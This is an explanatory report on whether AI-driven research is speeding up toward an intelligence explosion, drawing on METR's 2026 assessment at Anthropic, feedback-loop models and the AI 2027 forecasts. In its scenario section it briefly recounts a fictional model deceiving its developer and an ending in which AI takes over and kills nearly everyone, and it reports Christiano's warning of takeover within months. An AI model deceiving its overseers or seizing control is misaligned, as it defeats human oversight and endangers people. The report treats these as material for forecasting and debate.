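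Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see whether the real effect was that large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, scored 16 points lower and had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which implies a loop strength of a little under 0.6. Self-sustaining acceleration would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

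The fourfold figure comes from employees' own estimates and is probably too high. It also covers only people's productivity, while research depends on computing power too. Correcting for either would make the estimated loop weaker. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, the rate would have been 19 per cent per point, enough to pass the threshold.

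The result is even more sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues used a 2024 estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of ten times. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls from 15 per cent per point to about 7, and the loop would already be strong enough. They calculated the return to research by dividing one growth rate by another. For Stockfish, this shortcut gave nearly three times the more careful estimate. Recent changes may make it less reliable. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

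The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the large uncertainty, think the loop is strengthening, and do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

They also show how the loop could pass the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's computing use to almost nothing, total efficiency would at most double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is better at research whose results it can check quickly.

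An intelligence explosion could happen with most people hardly noticing. AI might improve rapidly at mathematics, programming and making algorithms more efficient, while remaining poor at work without clear tests of success. Those improvements would be enough for the feedback loop, but large economic effects probably require AI to be good at work that is harder to test. Progress could still spread to such work later, for example if AI researchers found a way for models to learn new tasks from much less data.

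Economic feedback could help AI progress accelerate even if the software loop is too weak by itself. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues' extended condition adds the strength of these economic loops to that of the software loop. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and progress could accelerate. They did not have the data to estimate the strength of the economic loops. These loops would also act more slowly than the software loop, since companies have to build data centres and power supplies, and opponents can stop them. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

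### Cruxes and probabilities

A model can turn a vague disagreement into one people can investigate. Suppose Marta and Jonas both accept λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5. Marta thinks better software will make experiments cheaper, so she gets r = 1.2. Jonas thinks useful experiments will have to grow with the largest models, so he gets r = 0.85. They now know they disagree about experiments, and the trials Cunningham and colleagues propose could narrow that disagreement before AI has taken over all research. Without the model, they might have to wait until afterwards to see whether the doublings became shorter.

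Models can also show which disagreements matter little, such as whether r is 0.95 or 1.05 during the first thousandfold improvement.

The probabilities from such models are much less useful. Forecasters usually run thousands of simulations with different inputs and report how many end in a fast takeoff. If 30 per cent do, that means 30 per cent of the input combinations they considered plausible produced one. More simulations would make the figure more precise without improving the inputs, and every simulation could use the same mistaken equation.

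Past data can test some parts of a model, such as the effect of computing power on test scores, but they cannot yet properly test the replacement of human researchers by AI, the step on which an explosion depends, because humans did nearly all the research in the period the data cover. Even the better-measured inputs can be wrong. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's 2023 model originally put artificial general intelligence in 2040. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer figures the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

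Better data would help with some of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public figures for spending on AI labour in research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much that labour contributes.

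## What can be observed in AI research itself

Much of the data that Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish exists only inside the companies. In autumn 2026, METR examined this data at length at one of them, Anthropic. Anthropic has also published its own measurements, and other evidence comes from tests of public models and trials with programmers. These sources measure different things, and their figures for the "speed-up" at Anthropic in 2026 range from 1.5 to 12 times.

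### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Four METR researchers examined Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), together they did the work of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied test scores for unreleased models, growth in computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and training efficiency. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

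METR had reason to expect little change. Research has diminishing returns and depends on computing power, so a marked acceleration would need an unusually large increase in some other input. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower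 than it was, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do, which would be a reason not to judge Anthropic by the combined figure.

The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Someone looking only at public models could still argue, thezvi concedes, that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace.

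METR's overall estimate is that the pace in October 2026 is double that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This applies only to tasks with clear tests of success. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. The estimate could be too high because the AECI focuses on easily checked work, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

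### How much of it is due to AI

METR attributed much of the acceleration to AI partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that growth in the computing power Anthropic uses to train models did not accelerate. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the faster progress, but 80,000 Hours explains that these could not have kept it going for so long. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration applies to October 2026, and other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

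If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI contributes 0.8 of the current 2. That is about 40 per cent of all current progress, not 80 per cent. Most of the rest comes from people, computing power and everything else that was already driving progress.

Ruling out causes works only if the list of causes is complete. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Companies could have made that advance without automating any research. Another such advance at Anthropic in late 2025 would have produced a similar bend in the curve. METR considered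 such explanations, but readers cannot check how it weighed them because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who thought the published report was "missing too much". It adds that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

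Anthropic had conflicting incentives. The coming sale of shares gave it a reason to stress rapid progress, but it had also committed to serious security measures by the time AI doubled its pace, which gave it a reason to report a figure below two.

### Does Anthropic's account conflict with METR's?

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below its threshold of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error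 in any of these estimates. The public version did not tell readers how close to the threshold Anthropic might be.

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that accompanied the model, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI. According to thezvi, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. These figures are compatible with METR's central estimates, which imply that AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

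In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, while Anthropic had said that they had not.

In September, Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. This share could rise without any change in the pace of research if AI took over tasks but did them no faster than people had.

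If Claude had done its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest had stayed the same, research would have become only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), assuming the shares correspond to time. A larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. This fits the Anthropic staff's statement to METR that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions.

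METR (2026) had warned about this possibility months earlier, in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, objecting that the company had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before automating all of it. It also criticised the staff survey behind the report for its small sample and coarse questions, and for counting one missing answer as a "no".

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The rise from less than 1 to 26 per cent is steep but covers only six months, and the tasks AI took over first may have been the easiest to hand over.

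### Code, task length and capability

Reports of faster AI research often mix three quantities that can change independently: how much code people and AI write, the length of the tasks AI can complete, and how quickly AI's overall capability rises.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Engineers who produce more code may also still wait just as long for the experiments that test it.

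A randomised trial could measure productivity more directly by letting programmers use AI on some tasks and not on others. METR's first such trial, from February to June 2025, found that experienced developers took about 20 per cent longer with AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second trial, begun in August 2025, did not give a reliable update. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

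As AI becomes more useful, the best method of measuring its usefulness becomes harder to apply, and researchers have to rely more on self-reports. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's productivity does not mean an equal gain for the whole company.

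Task length is more clearly defined. METR's time horizon, at a 50 per cent success rate, was one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. These figures date from January 2026, before a correction lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. They implied that the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

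A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster research. If a system completes a 16-hour task half the time, someone still has to check which attempts worked, which may take hours. A company can also lengthen the horizon by spending more on training, without any help from AI researchers. METR has also been running out of long tasks, and by May 2026 it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

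Growth in overall capability is the measure most relevant to an intelligence explosion, because it reflects the results of research rather than the activity. But its causes are the hardest to identify, because it is the measure furthest removed from the research work itself.

| Measure at Anthropic | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Quantity of output |
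| Staff's own estimates, October 2026 | About 12 times | Individual productivity |
| Research that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | Who directs the work |
| AECI growth since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Rise in test scores |
| METR's overall estimate, October 2026 | About 2 times | Progress on well-specified tasks |

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

Cotra explains how a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with progress only doubling. Capability comes from both training compute and better methods. The growth of training compute did not accelerate, so methods must have improved more than twice as fast as before. She allows for a factor of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

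Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must increase by the square of the desired gain, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Cotra thinks that after several months of it, researchers would need a gain of about 10 times to keep up the doubled pace.

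Her result is close to the staff's own estimate, but both figures are rough. The squaring assumes that labour and experiments have equal weight. If labour counted for two-thirds, a 2- to 3-fold gain in methods would require only about 2.8 to 5.2 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming scarcer.

If Cotra is right, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. If staff reported a 20-fold gain next year, the feedback loop could be getting stronger, or researchers could need that much help just to maintain the same pace. Telling these apart would require measuring the pace of progress itself.

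### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues describes the difference in terms of the loop's strength. If the strength is 0.6, a 10 per cent gain in research productivity leads to a further gain of 6 per cent, then 3.6, then about 2.2, and so on, and the total levels off at 25 per cent. If the strength is 1.1, each gain is larger than the one before.

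In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, where a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, that implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, well below their rough estimate of a little under 0.6. If he is right, the advance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 raised research productivity by only about 25 to 60 per cent, whereas a self-sustaining loop would have needed a tenfold rise.

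METR's findings make such a weak loop less plausible. AI is very unlikely to have nearly doubled Anthropic's pace while raising research productivity by so little, although METR's figures include models newer than Opus 4.8. Naam's broader conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining could be right even if his factor is too large, because a strength of 0.6 is still below the threshold.

The staff polls don't settle this either. Suppose productivity did double between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If the two are five points apart on the capability index, productivity rose by about 15 per cent per point, which is the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculated for the loop. If they are ten points apart, it rose by about 7 per cent per point, less than half the threshold. Both results are based only on an informal poll and leave out the need for experiments.

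### What would tell a lasting speed-up from an explosion

The headline figure of 1.9 compares two straight lines, one for progress before October 2025 and a steeper one for progress since. A lasting but limited speed-up would produce a single bend like this, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep making the line steeper. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. It also found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

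| Observation | If the speed-up is lasting but limited | If the loop sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress over the next few years | Stays near its new level | Keeps rising |
| Progress when computing power stops growing | Slows | Continues to accelerate |
| AI's help to each researcher | Grows, but the pace does not | Grows, and the pace rises too |
| Time between generations of models | Levels off | Keeps shrinking until it meets a practical limit |

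The first test will take a long time to produce a clear result. METR's estimate from a year of data was an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace. If next year's interval is proportionally as wide, a true rise from 2 to 3 times the old pace might be hard to detect. Progress would have to accelerate a great deal, or for several years, before test scores alone could confirm the acceleration.

The second test would be more decisive, but companies rarely provide the conditions for it. METR established only that the growth of training compute did not *accelerate*. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, and some of the faster progress may depend on that growth. A chip shortage or an agreed limit on chip use would show how much of the progress does.

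Ord's generation time depends on whether one model did much of the work on the next. Anthropic finished training three new models in about four months, but those dates don't show how much each model contributed to the next, so they don't establish that a fast feedback loop is already under way.

A more autonomous AI researcher would be important evidence, but mainly about whether research can be automated, which is the first step toward an intelligence explosion. McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If it could, people would no longer limit how fast AI could improve AI, but ideas might still become scarce faster than AI got better at finding them.

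Measures that don't depend on a fixed set of test questions would help. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI published a record in November 2026 of how its models' "perplexity" had improved over time and urged other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Researchers can use it to compare models released many years apart, as long as they test them on the same text. But it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and would miss gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

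Outsiders also need repeated access. Anthropic has promised to analyze the pace of its own research, and Mother Jones reports that the company will give six METR staff access like that of employees. Each company still decides whether to grant such access. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it would not show whether research at competitors is moving at a constant pace or speeding up.

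## What scenarios and role-play exercises show

METR's measurements at Anthropic end in October 2026. Researchers write scenarios or ask people to role-play them to work out what might happen next and who would have to make which decisions.

### Three uses of a scenario

Exploratory scenarios describe a set of different futures, usually without giving their probabilities. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, built from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one scenario AI disappoints. In another, a system appears that may count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and people worry about whether they can control it. A scenario does not have a 20 per cent chance just because it is one of five, since five uncertainties can combine in 32 ways even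 with only two settings each. Officials can test a policy against each scenario and look for those in which it fails. The office's newer *AI Scenarios 2030*, which includes a future in which AI "takes off", and the OECD's four scenarios serve the same purpose.

A predictive scenario describes its authors' single best guess. The best-known example is *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), who say they aimed for "predictive accuracy" and were not recommending anything.

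A normative scenario describes a future to aim for and how to get there. The AI Futures Project, which also produced AI 2027, published *AI 2040: Plan A* by August 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, followed by an international agreement, for which they pointed to AI 2040. They expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work, so the year in the title is not their forecast for a world that continues on its current course. A normative scenario can be useful even if it never comes true, provided its steps are feasible and its goal is worth having.

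### How AI 2027 was written and how its explosion unfolds

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a shorter scenario in 2021. It got many things wrong but anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wrote AI 2027 because no good scenario followed events all the way through.

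The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played out the events, and on comments from more than 100 people. After writing an ending in which companies and countries race ahead, they added a more hopeful one that branched off from roughly the same events. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

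The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Chinese spies steal one of its models in early 2027. By March, OpenBrain's AI has automated coding, and 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times normal speed. Research speeds up far less, because the copies share limited computing power for experiments. Later models also take over choosing research directions. By September, OpenBrain makes about a year's progress in algorithms every week, and superintelligence follows within months.

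In Astral Codex Ten's *AI 2027*, Alexander says the scenario's team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power. Most said somewhat faster, and the scenario compounds these modest gains into a takeoff of about a year.

The two endings diverge when OpenBrain finds evidence that its newest model is deceiving it. If the company carries on, AI takes over and eventually kills nearly everyone. If it slows down and builds safer models, people keep control, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the result as rule by a few dozen technology executives and American officials. Both endings include an intelligence explosion, so the scenario also shows why the probability of an explosion differs from the probability of disaster.

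### Ten likely steps

Suppose a scenario needs ten events to happen in turn, and each has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If each event has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all ten falls to about 11 per cent, and if each has a 70 per cent chance, it falls below 3 per cent.

Every detail added to a story makes it less probable, but it can also make the story more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations within a year, and another for the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations in that time. The second group gave the higher figure, although a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than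 a suspension alone.

The usual reply is that a scenario stands for a family of similar paths. Kokotajlo and colleagues call theirs one of many possible futures. The Chinese theft, for instance, adds pressure to race, but OpenBrain's research could speed up without it. If an explosion requires only four of the ten steps, its chance rises to 66 per cent. If each of those four also has an even chance of happening another way when the first route fails, the chance of each step rises from 90 to 95 per cent, and the chance of all four to 81 per cent.

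An intelligence explosion could happen by more than one route, so a scenario's overly specific plot is not a good reason to dismiss the possibility. But the routes take different amounts of time, so their variety gives much less support to the scenario's date for the explosion. There are also groups of similar paths that lead to no explosion, and a scenario writer who follows only one path to its end may not notice how many there are.

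Alexander suggested reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, which implies about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast. That probability applies to the scenario's speed, not its plot, and reflected the team's separate forecasts. Readers can use the story to check which steps the intelligence explosion depends on.

### titotal's critique and the reply

The scenario's dates relied partly on a statistical model. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer could, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extended the trend in METR's time horizon. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped write the forecast, but says in its own *AI 2027* that it gave less probability to an early date than the AI Futures Project did.

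In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of this work. Part of it concerned a version of the model in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in about four years, however short it is at the start.

If a superhuman coder is 15 doublings away, the model reaches it in about 40 months. If AI could initially handle only tasks a thousandth as long, it would need ten more doublings. These would add less than seven months, because each doubling is faster than the last, whereas they would add 50 months if the doubling time were constant. The date therefore depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and surprisingly little on METR's measurements of current systems.

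titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data poorly, and that a graph the team had shared did not show what the model actually produced. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since acknowledged an error in that graph.

The forecasters replied that the criticism did not overturn their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they challenged others to build a better model. Lifland at first thought the criticism would not move the team's median date much, but later said it plausibly would. In July 2025, corrections to the model helped move his date for AGI from 2031 to 2033. That December, the project published a new model that handled AI's contribution to research differently.

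titotal's objection about the curve is strong, because a reader could easily have mistaken an assumption for something the data showed. It does not show that early automation is unlikely. But being the best model available is a reason to prefer it to other models, not a reason to trust it.

### How the authors graded it

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first months with what happened. In February 2026 they estimated that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in a preliminary update in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. They judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

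| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| How much AI speeds up software research | Rising during 2025 | At the end of 2025, about the level they had originally assumed for the scenario's start |

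The 65 per cent figure gives a simple forecast. In the scenario, the takeoff runs through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the average obscured the most important miss. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level. The average came mostly from measures such as test scores and data-centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. One reply was that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but they could be paying for many things other than help with AI research, so the objection still stands.

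The grade also covers the easier part of the scenario. For its first two years, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends, as many other forecasts did, and its most distinctive claims concern 2027. A high mark for 2025 is some evidence that the scenario reflects an understanding of the industry, but it gives little reason to believe the scenario's account of AI systems improving one another.

### How the dates moved

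When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029, and 48 per cent in later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent.

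The published dates refer to several milestones, including the automated coder, the SAR and TED-AI, which the project also calls "AGI".

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); AGI (Lifland) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
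| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's forecast for AGI moved to 2035 in November 2025. Newspapers then reported that the forecasters had postponed the end of the world. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* compared the scenario's date of 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says such reports contained substantial errors. Comparing the scenario's year with a later median exaggerates the change, but the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo said that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

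By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this to faster growth in METR's time horizon and to Claude Opus 4.6's abilities, which persuaded Kokotajlo that an automated coder would need a one-year horizon rather than a three-year one.

In August the project changed its method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, they tracked the amount above 1. If uplift were 1.4 and the excess of 0.4 doubled every six months, programmers would work five times as fast after about 20 months. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, and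 they wrote that they felt somewhat more confident.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Less than three months later, the project published an update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", mainly because METR had reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This fits METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, if that share is used as an exponent (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the team's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. According to the update, the speed-up was five months ahead of AI 2027, although the same kind of measure had been far behind in the February grading.

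All the forecasters now expected a SAR in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The title makes a stronger claim than these forecasts, because a SAR would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. The forecasters gave probabilities between 35 and 65 per cent for TED-AI before 2028.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
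| Extend Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain the loop | During 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

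These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several use Anthropic's data or its staff's opinions, and METR's estimate affects others. If Anthropic's recent progress was a temporary burst, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

The last method depends heavily on one number, the estimate that AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times. The forecasters discarded every simulation that did not match it, and the remaining simulations came from an extreme part of the original forecast. METR's plausible range for the total acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, the same calculation gives an AI effect of about 1.2, the level the forecasters used for May 2026. AI's effect would then have grown little or not at all since May, and the February date would lose most of its support.

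Lifland and colleagues had not settled on why their model had failed to predict METR's finding. Events with a 4 per cent chance do sometimes happen, so a single surprise doesn't prove a model wrong. But the forecasts moved by years within a few months, and a planner should expect them to move again, in either direction.

### Christiano and the sceptics

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, went further in November 2026. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. According to the blogger Zvi, Christiano also warned that AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until security and control were much better.

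Christiano's forecast is about consequences, whereas the AI Futures Project's dates are for capabilities. A disaster on that scale could happen without an intelligence explosion. The forecast's short deadline is an advantage, but because "reasonable chance" could mean 5 per cent or 40, the absence of such a disaster by May 2027 would be only weak evidence against it.

Mother Jones calls the six-month warning an outlier even among people who fear disaster from AI, most of whom think such extreme risks are a few years away. It also notes that this circle is small. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who drew similarly alarming conclusions from METR's findings, so the two are not fully independent voices.

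Zvi thinks the updates go in the right direction but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below half. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also thinks much of the sudden change in opinion was overdue, because the companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

Ramez Naam disputes the evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google about tasks that staff actually gave to AI. Models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. He calculates that AI 2027 overestimated the length of real tasks that models could complete by more than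 a hundredfold.

Part of this gap was expected. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast. A hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so if real tasks lengthened as quickly as test tasks, doubling every four months, they would reach today's predicted length in a little over two years. Naam's more serious claim is that real tasks are lengthening much more slowly. His evidence covers OpenAI from June to October 2026, so a longer record could change that conclusion.

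OpenAI's November data also suggest a weaker effect than METR found at Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI's rate of progress had risen only slightly, although many staff used AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. The two companies may really differ, or one of the measurements may be misleading, so a forecast for the whole industry should not rest on Anthropic's data alone.

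Other critics reject the scenario more broadly. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience quoted in The Independent, called AI 2027 "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, thinks the scenario starts useful discussions, though he disagrees with its timeline. Barez's view is easier to defend, because a scenario can reveal a gap in a government's plans even if its dates are wrong.

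### Acting out the decisions

In a role-play exercise, players decide what the people in the story do. In Intelligence Rising, a game its organisers use to train present and future decision-makers, teams represent governments and AI companies. They choose policies and which technologies to develop, openly or in secret, and facilitators work out the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

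Races between teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. International agreements often emerged, but players struggled to make them last. Cyber security mattered a great deal because one theft could end a lead that a team had spent years building. Unexpected crises also changed the course of games.

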